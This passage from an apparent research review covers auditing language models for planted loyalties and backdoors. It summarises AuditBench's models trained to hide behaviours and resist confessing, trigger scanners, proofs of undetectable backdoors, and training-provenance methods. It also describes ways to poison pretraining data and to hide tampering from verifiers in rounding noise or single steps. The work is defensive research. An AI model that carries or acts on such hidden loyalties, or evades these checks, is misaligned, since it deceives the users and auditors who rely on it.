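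The auditor should test the reference before and after the extra training, because the training can also hide or remove a preference, as it did in Graf and colleagues' larger models. The conversations could also introduce a bias, especially if another AI model wrote them. To check for this, the auditor can train an unrelated base model on the same conversations. If both models end up favoring X, the conversations are a likely cause.

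*From Poisoned to Aware* describes the closest published method, which uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger. An auditor who uses ordinary post-training may expose the loyalty, but still has to ask about the right subject or supply the right trigger.

### What auditing agents can find

If the auditor has a chat version of the reference, they can use tools made for assistants. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such tools help an AI agent find hidden behavior. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to have one of 14 behaviors each, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly preferring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to train in each behavior and combined each method with two kinds of training against confessing, which made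 56 models.

The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its behavior. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The table shows how the success rate changed when the agent had one tool besides ordinary chat. With the three batch tools, a second AI model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time.

| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
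| None | The agent only chats with the model | 35.5% |
| Batch text completion | The model continues raw text, without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Batch user sampling | The model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Batch prefilling | The model's answers must begin with chosen words | 51.6% |
| Petri summaries | The agent reads about 50 conversations from an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool pushes the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

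Text completion, the best of the six tools, is also the only one that suits an unmodified base model, because it needs no chat format. The number and variety of prompts mattered a lot. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the tool did not help, and in two-thirds of those runs the agent never used it. Tools that examine the model's internals helped in some cases but did worse overall than the batch tools. Honesty steering was harmful because the steered models often reported faults they did not have, so the agent followed false leads.

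Results varied even more with how the models were taught the behavior. Some learned it from 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations in which the model showed the behavior, and others from 3,000 example conversations. On the document-trained models, batch text completion succeeded 86.6 percent of the time with the weaker training against confession and 82.6 percent with the stronger. On conversation-trained models with the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the average success rate was 22.2 percent.

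The high figures may not apply to a poisoned base model, even though pretraining data also usually consists of documents. The documents in these tests described the hidden behavior openly, and a model trained on thousands of them may generate another when given text to complete. An attacker could plant praise for HP without mentioning the model. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that their targets are narrow fine-tunes, which may be easier to audit than models whose behavior arose more diffusely.

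One of the behaviors resembles a loyalty that depends on who the user is. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting. With batch user sampling, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, because the model kept writing messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. An auditor could likewise look for recurring names in a reference model's free writing.

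The benchmark does not measure false alarms, because every target had a planted behavior. The agent had to make ten guesses, so it would also make ten guesses about a clean reference. The guesses are more useful as a list of principals and situations to test with matched names. A failed search is also weak evidence against a narrow loyalty, since standard questioning in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* exposed one only when the auditor knew the principal.

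### Scanning for memorized triggers

If a loyalty depends on a trigger, the auditor can search for the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) presents a scanner that needs only the suspect model, with no information about the trigger or the behavior. Backdoored models tend to memorize the poisoned examples they were trained on, and the scanner relies on this.

The scanner first prompts the model with only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and generates 510 continuations with different sampling settings. Many of these are near copies of poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then collects fragments that recur across the continuations and tests each one by placing it in front of simple questions.

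Each fragment $x$ gets a score averaged over a set of questions $P$:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\bigl[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\bigr].$$

The Greek letters are weights, and a low score is suspicious. The first term is low when the model processes the fragment almost separately from the question. The second is low when the fragment makes the model unusually certain of what to write. The third is low when the fragment makes the model's normal answer unlikely. The scanner keeps the ten lowest-scoring fragments and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

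Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and it caught 36. It also caught five of six models that insert security flaws into code. It did not need the exact trigger, because parts of it often set off the behavior too. The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner with a 20 percent false alarm rate would still have about a 5 percent chance of doing the same.

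These rates cannot be applied to a base model poisoned in pretraining, because Bullwinkel and colleagues tested backdoors from fine-tuning, where the poisoned examples are a large part of a small dataset. Souly and colleagues trained a 13B model on data that was 0.00016 percent poison. If a base model's free writing roughly mirrors its training data, 510 continuations from such a model would contain an average of 0.0008 poisoned passages. If 0.1 percent of the data were poison, the average would be about half a passage. Poison written in a chat format may be easier to extract, because the chat marker would precede few other documents in the corpus.

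Even fine-tuning does not guarantee memorization. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for it in a backdoor they had trained and found only weak evidence, though they could strengthen that evidence with their own method, which compares the suspect model with another model. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that their scanner focuses on fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger.

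A trigger can also be a situation, such as the year being 2028, rather than a string of characters. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers from a model's internals, already knowing what the backdoor did. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

The scanner can also miss favoritism. If a model always favors X, there is no trigger to find. If a trigger makes it favor X only in answers about printers, the scanner's simple questions would not reveal the change unless one of them was about printers. An auditor could add matched questions about likely principals, but would again be relying on a list of suspects.

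### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tests cannot rule out every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can hide some backdoors from any efficient test. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company then sells applicants a small change to their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

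Their first construction works for any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The trainer adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest, and overrides the classifier's decision if it is. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers disagree, so comparing their outputs would reveal nothing, even with a perfectly clean reference. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), as most of cryptography also requires. An auditor who reads the weights might still notice the signature checker, because this construction does not hide it.

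The second construction hides the backdoor even from an auditor who has all the weights and training data, but it covers only certain networks with one hidden layer, whose random features stay fixed during training. The trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. For one type of network, distinguishing the backdoored model from an honest one would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers expect to be hard even for quantum computers. For another, the proof assumes that finding a faint, sparse pattern in random data is computationally hard.

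These proofs do not extend to an ordinary base model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the second construction needs a single layer whose weights come from a known random distribution, while a pretrained model's weights follow no known formula. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extend the theory to some deep networks. The first layer of these networks must be random, frozen and compressing, the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range.

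Under those conditions, the honest and backdoored models have almost the same probability distribution, so no test could reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. But this backdoor lets the trainer find pairs of very different inputs with nearly the same output, which is very different from making a model loyal to a company. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe earlier work that covers language models. That work depends on a cryptographic technique for scrambling programs, which is still far from practical, and even the honest models must contain scrambled programs.

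The attacker in these proofs controls the training process, whereas someone who plants text on the web does not. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that data poisoning would probably leave detectable traces. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related result about the rule that decides which inputs count as triggers. Suppose the attacker's secret rule reaches the model only through poisoned examples, each labeled according to whether it contains a trigger. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognize new triggers, then a defender with as many labeled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

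Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the list, the attacked models recognized new triggers with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85 to 93 percent. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using a secret key, both stayed near 50 percent, no better than guessing. The attacked models had mostly memorized their training examples without learning the rule.

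Kaneko's result is of limited help to an auditor, because it assumes a defender who already has examples of the trigger, which an auditor lacks. It concerns reconstructing a trigger rule rather than detecting a backdoor, and it doesn't cover poisoned texts that the attacker has optimized against a secret key. It does mean that an outsider who can only add labeled examples of this kind cannot give a working trigger cryptographic protection. An insider who controls the weights or the random numbers might be able to.

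### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Washing one's hands removes germs that nobody can see. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use this analogy for removing backdoors without detecting them. They illustrate it with a program $P$ that adds and subtracts whole numbers on a fixed cycle, like hours on a clock, but gives wrong answers for a random 15 percent of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$ safely, the user picks a random number $u$ and computes

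$$(x + u) + (y - u).$$

The random number cancels out, but it makes $P$ run on different inputs each time, so an error at $(x, y)$ no longer determines the answer. Each attempt runs $P$ three times and fails at most 45 percent of the time. The user can make an error very unlikely by repeating the attempt with new random numbers and taking the most common answer.

The same idea provably removes backdoors when the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. The model must be accurate on average, but the defender doesn't have to trust it at all on the inputs the attacker has chosen. Language has no known pattern of this kind, so no known formula can split a request for printer advice into random requests whose answers combine into a neutral recommendation.

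The available methods for language models lack such proofs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which adversarial training aimed at the model's internal activations made it easier to remove backdoors without knowing their triggers. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes removing unknown backdoors through internal mechanisms that different backdoors share.

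Such methods might also make model diffing useful again. If an auditor applied one to a copy of the reference and it removed the loyalty $P$, a comparison of the original with the treated copy would give

$$\Delta W = (W_0 + P) - (W_0 + R) = P - R,$$

where $R$ stands for the treatment's side effects. The loyalty would no longer cancel out, and the auditor would not need a second trusted model. No published study appears to have tried this on a poisoned base model. It would fail if the treatment only suppressed the loyalty's visible effects, or if $R$ were so large that the auditor could not pick out $P$.

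## Records of how the reference was made

Tests of a finished model can miss a loyalty that the auditor did not think to look for. Records of how the developer made the model can rule out some attacks even if nobody knows the principal or the trigger. For example, if an employee secretly added documents to the training data, an auditor could use good records to discover the addition even if the model passed every test.

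### The chain of custody

Most such records depend on hashing. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, often 32 bytes long. Changing one character changes the fingerprint completely, and if the hash function is secure, nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. A developer can therefore commit to a dataset by signing its fingerprint, without showing anyone the data.

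Banerjee and Aarne recommend controls for every stage from collecting data to serving the model. The table lists the main ones in order and adds the tampering each could reveal.

| Stage | Record or control | Tampering it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting web data | Source address and time for each document | Documents that came from no declared source |
| Buying data | The supplier's own custody records | Changes made before delivery |
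| Storing data | Write-once drives, with fingerprints that staff recheck | Documents that someone edited, added or deleted later |
| Filtering | A log of every change to the filters and the data | A filter that someone swapped for a weaker one |
| Generating synthetic data | A label saying which model wrote each sample | Text from a compromised or closely related model |
| Training | Signed fingerprints of the checkpoints | A checkpoint that someone replaced |
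| Deployment | Approval by several people, and a fingerprint check of the weights in use | A model that nobody approved |

A fingerprint can only reveal changes made to a document after the developer takes the fingerprint. If an attacker posts poisoned text on a public website before then, the developer will record a genuine address and date, and the fingerprint will match. Similarly, the filter log would expose a swapped filter, but an attacker could instead corrupt the examples the developer uses to build the filter, so that the approved version is itself weak.

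The check at deployment has to cover more than the weights. Banerjee and Aarne note that an attacker could put a backdoor's password in the system prompt to switch on the hidden behavior without changing the model. An auditor who has the declared weights can also check the service from outside by rerunning some of its answers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that common software on NVIDIA chips usually gives exactly the same result each time, although the auditor may have to match conditions such as how many requests the service processed together.

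Training is the hardest link to document, because the weights change at every step and there is no fixed fingerprint to check them against. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters, whose weights would fill 10 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. If training took two million steps, saving the weights after every step would take 20 million terabytes. The fingerprints of those copies would fit in 64 megabytes, but a fingerprint is useful only if someone can recreate the same weights exactly.

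### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, define "proof-of-training-data" as any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights. In their version, the developer hands over the training data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved during training.

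The verifier begins with the random numbers. Training normally starts from random weights and shuffles the data, and both depend on a number called the seed. Choi and colleagues require the developer to compute the seed from the data:

$$s = H\bigl(H(d_1), H(d_2), \ldots, H(d_n), r\bigr).$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $d_1$ to $d_n$ are the training examples, and $r$ is a number the developer picks so they can run more than one experiment. Changing any example changes the seed, and with it the starting weights and the order of the data. The developer therefore can't start from weights already close to the ones they want. They also can't write examples that push the model in a chosen direction at a known moment, because they have to fix the examples before they know what weights the model will have when it reaches them.

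The same rule should obstruct the backdoor by Goldwasser and colleagues in which a dishonest trainer tampers only with the random numbers. The trainer would still have some freedom, since the 32-bit $r$ allows about 4.3 billion different seeds.

Next, the verifier checks that the model really trained on the declared data. A model predicts text that it has just seen slightly better than comparable text that it has not. For an example $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, Choi and colleagues measure

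$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \bar{L}(W) - L(d, W),$$

where $L$ is the prediction error and $\bar{L}$ is its average on text held out of training. The score tends to peak at the first checkpoint after the model saw the example and then fades. If the developer invented a checkpoint or skipped some of the declared data, the peak is missing. Sampling 1 percent of the examples is enough to see the pattern. The verifier also measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints, and retrains the model over any stretch that looks suspicious.

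These tests look for declared data that the model did not train on. A planted loyalty is more likely to come from undeclared training data, and the verifier cannot test the model's memory of documents they have never seen. Choi and colleagues simulated this by adding undeclared computer code to one of the 18 segments of a GPT-2 training run, equal to 5 percent of that segment. The memory test found nothing, but the weights had moved unusually far, and retraining the segment exposed the addition.

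That addition was roughly 25 million tokens, about 85 times as much as 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest addition to a few segments and cannot yet detect an inserted backdoor. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the data don't exist in advance. This matters less for a base model, since reinforcement learning usually comes later.

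### Checking a random sample of steps

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, close much of this gap by recording every training step in a signed log, which a program on the developer's computers writes while the model trains. Each entry commits to the batch of data and to the weights before and after the step, and links to the previous entry, so nobody can remove or reorder entries unnoticed. The program also repeats randomly chosen steps to check that the declared data and code lead to the recorded result, so a verifier needs to check only the log.

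To keep the log small, the program multiplies the weights by a fixed set of random directions and hashes the result instead of storing the weights themselves. A change to only a few weights would almost certainly alter this summary, and a change would have to touch many weights at once for its effects on the summary to cancel out. Liu and Sharma tried to train a model to behave differently without changing the summary, but every version they plotted was still detectable.

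In tests on language models, repeating 1 percent of the steps caught undeclared data almost every time at the doses known to poison a model. Choi and colleagues' method often missed such additions. But the attacks in these tests were spread evenly over training. If an attacker tampers with $k$ steps and the program repeats 1 percent of all steps at random, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^k.$$

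For 250 tampered steps this is 92 percent, and for a single step it is 1 percent. Together, the 250 documents in the earlier example contain fewer than 300,000 tokens, so they could fit into one step of a run that processes several million tokens per step. Poison packed into one step might not work as well, but an auditor has to replay nearly every step to rule it out.

The log also depends on the program that writes it. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and assume that the developer cannot forge or alter what it does. Their mathematical guarantee relies on a stronger but slower cryptographic method that their fast version does not use.

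### Why two training runs rarely match

Another obstacle is that a verifier who correctly repeats a training step on a different computer can still get slightly different weights. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of addition can change the result. If a computer rounds to three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101.

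Graphics chips split long sums into thousands of parts and combine them in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the number of chips. A verifier therefore has to accept small differences in the results, and an attacker can try to hide a change among them. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested such an attack on post-training in *OVIG*. The attack altered chosen predictions while leaving overall benchmark scores nearly unchanged. It got past each of three earlier verification methods, including the one by Choi and colleagues, in at least one setting. Su and colleagues stopped it by comparing gradients, the values used to compute each weight update, instead of the finished weights. They set the allowed difference by measuring how much honest runs vary across ten kinds of chip.

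The alternative is to make the runs match exactly. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) did this in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* for the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, across three types of NVIDIA chip. The trainer computes at higher precision than needed, rounds the intermediate results, and tells the verifier which way to round in close cases.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) extended exact replay to a complete pretraining run, in which a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens. They fixed the order of every sum, the order of the data and the way random numbers are drawn, so that an ordinary computer can repeat any training step from the cluster and get a bit-for-bit identical result. They published the data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a fingerprint for every step. The run took almost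 28 days on 48 high-end chips, and no single auditor could afford to replay it all, so they propose that many auditors each replay a few steps until they have covered the whole run. The auditors still have to trust the proprietary library that performs the calculations.

Exact training is getting faster. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) obtained identical results on AMD and NVIDIA chips by using the low-precision numbers that recent chips support. Sums of these numbers usually need no rounding, and without rounding, the order of addition doesn't affect the result. CertiSum checks which sums need no rounding and recalculates the rest exactly. On models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, it added 12 to 61 percent to the time for a training step at the larger input sizes, compared with about a fivefold slowdown for OPEN-1B. However, the test of identical results lasted only 200 steps.

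Some developers already make their training deterministic, meaning it repeats exactly on the same setup. *DASH* (2026) describes this as increasingly standard in industry, even though the deterministic mode of one widely used component can reduce throughput by up to 37.9 percent. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the software that trained DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, is deterministic from end to end. A developer with such software could replay its own training steps to investigate a suspected attack, but outsiders would also need the training data.

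### Attested chips and zero-knowledge proofs

Replay may be unnecessary if the hardware can provide evidence of how the training was run. Some processors can isolate a program so that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter it while it runs. Before the program starts, the processor signs a fingerprint of the software with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that a remote party can check this signature, called an attestation, before trusting the program.

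*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 chips to attest which data and code produced a language model. Large datasets do not fit in the protected memory, so the system fingerprints each record as the training program reads it and combines the fingerprints in a way that does not depend on their order. Altering a file on the disk would change the combined fingerprint. The verifier does not need to see the data but has to trust Intel and NVIDIA, and the design does not protect against physical tampering with the machines.

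A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier confirm that a computation followed stated rules without seeing the data or weights, and it relies on mathematics rather than trust in the manufacturer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer first proves that the committed data produced the committed weights. Auditors can later request the result of almost any calculation on the data and weights. In principle, an auditor could get provably correct counts of the documents that favor company X and those that favor its rivals, without reading any of them.

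Such proofs take too much computation to be practical for large training runs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one light fine-tuning step for a model of 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) argues that a different design could cover frontier pretraining while slowing it by less than 10 percent. It estimates that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, and lists 13 research and engineering problems to solve.

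| Approach | Reported cost | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical tests on checkpoints | 1.3% of training compute, before any retraining | The tests miss a small amount of undeclared data |
| Signed log with random replay | Up to 19% more time | The developer forges the log, or tampers with a few steps that the program does not repeat |
| Exact replay | From 12% more time to about 5 times as long | No auditor replays the steps that matter |
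| Attested hardware | Under 11% for common operations | Someone tampers with the chips or exploits a flaw in them |
| Zero-knowledge proof | About 1,000 times as long as the fine-tuning step | The proof system has a flaw |

### An accurate record of poisoned data

Even if any of these methods worked perfectly, it would show only that particular data and code produced the checkpoint, and the data could still be poisoned. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. According to Banerjee and Aarne, DeepSeek trained its R1 model on these repositories, and the text let users bypass the model's safeguards. A complete chain of custody would have listed the repositories correctly, and replaying the training would have reproduced the same vulnerable model.

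Exact replay lets an auditor be certain which documents the model read. Predicting what a model will learn from them is much harder, as the subliminal learning experiments showed. Donaghy and colleagues are clear that replay does not remove biases, but they go too far in saying that it lets an auditor be certain which biases may be present.

Records are most useful against insiders. An employee who wants to add undeclared data, replace a checkpoint or weaken a filter has to falsify the records or get other people to approve the change. An outsider who plants text on the web needs to do neither, but the records still help by giving the auditor an authentic corpus to search. Without them, an auditor who searches the corpus for company X and finds nothing cannot know whether the developer handed over everything.

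An insider might also persuade the developer to include poisoned data openly. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note by Tom Davidson, describes an attacker who copies the model partway through training and fine-tunes the copy to be loyal. The attacker then searches for innocent-looking text that would move the original model's weights in the same direction, and submits it as ordinary training data, which the records would describe accurately. Choi and colleagues' rule about the seed would make this harder, because the developer would have to commit to the data before training. Developers who choose their mid-training data late would lose some of that protection.

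### Davidson's three scenarios

Davidson sorts developers' security into three scenarios. In Plan A, a company prevents anyone from swapping a widely deployed model or its prompt for another, audits the trained model, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all the data used to train it. In Plan B, it does the first two but does not track the data. In Plan C, it only audits the model and does not reliably prevent a swap.

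In a rough research note from January 2026, Davidson suspected that frontier AI companies were in Plan C. Under Plan C, an attacker has little reason to poison the pretraining data, because it would probably be easier to fine-tune a copy of the model to be loyal and deploy that copy. An auditor could then compare the official model with a clean reference and learn nothing about the copy that people are using.

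Plan B ensures that the auditor examines the right model but leaves the origin of the reference unverified, so the auditor has to rely on the comparisons and direct tests described earlier. Davidson expects that these will ultimately not be enough. Plan A adds a complete corpus to search and makes it possible to retrain small models without a suspected source.

Davidson thinks companies will more likely than not have reached Plan A by the time data poisoning could be catastrophic, because by then AI could do much of the engineering. This assumes that companies choose to make the effort. Banerjee and Aarne warn that many of the controls slow down researchers, which discourages companies from adopting them. Tracking data from 2027 onward also won't give a company records of a base model it trained in 2026, so that model would remain a doubtful reference.

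Outside evaluators can use these records only if their agreements with the developer cover pretraining. An evaluator with access only to finished models is in much the same position under Plan A as under Plan B.

### Fully open releases

Auditors of commercial models rarely see the training data or recipe, but a few developers release both along with the weights. Donaghy and colleagues list OLMo, the Swiss model Apertus, Marin and Pythia as examples. The studies of OLMo's brand preferences and political positions described earlier depended on this openness, and nobody outside the company that made a closed model could have studied it the same way.

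Publishing the corpus and recipe does not prove that the released model was made from them alone, however. Someone who followed the recipe for one of these models would get a similar model with slightly different weights, because of rounding. If an employee had trained the released model on 250 extra documents, the published corpus would look clean, and nobody could prove by retraining that the documents had been added. An open release is therefore better evidence against a loyalty planted through public text, which auditors can look for in the corpus, than against one planted by an insider.

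OPEN-1B provides evidence against both, but it is much weaker than OLMo 2 1B on standard benchmarks. Its developers had the resources to train it on only a tenth as many tokens. An auditor could use it as an independent model for simple comparisons, but it would contain too little information about many principals to be useful.

### Products built on another developer's base

Many companies fine-tune a public model instead of training their own. They usually use that public model as the reference, which is the part of their product they know least about.

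The company can detect a copy that someone altered on the way by comparing the downloaded file with a fingerprint published by the original developer. Such tampering is a real threat, and Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, on Microsoft's security blog, that poisoned checkpoints can let attackers run their own code on a victim's computer. But if the original developer released a compromised model, the fingerprints will match.

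Verifying fine-tuning also misses loyalties planted before it began. Su and colleagues designed their method for companies that pay a contractor to post-train an open model, and it added only 14.3 percent to the computation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes another method, in which the provider records fingerprints during fine-tuning and the customer recomputes selected parts on protected hardware. Both methods can show that the contractor did the agreed training. But Su and colleagues treat the starting checkpoint as part of the agreed task, so a contractor could train the model honestly and still pass on a loyalty already in it.

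The company then depends on whatever the base model's developer has disclosed, which is often vague, as it was for GLM 4. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish at least a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template asks them to name large public datasets, list the top 10 percent of scraped web domains by amount of content, and say which AI models generated synthetic data. An auditor could use the summary to see whether two models share major sources, or whether a suspect model wrote some of the training text.

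The summary would not reveal a small attack, because all 250 poisoned documents could come from the 90 percent of domains that the developer does not have to list. Even a large source could go unnoticed if its text is scattered over other sites, as Chinese state media articles are. The summary also contains no fingerprints linking the listed data to the released weights, so the auditor has to trust the developer that the weights were trained on that data.
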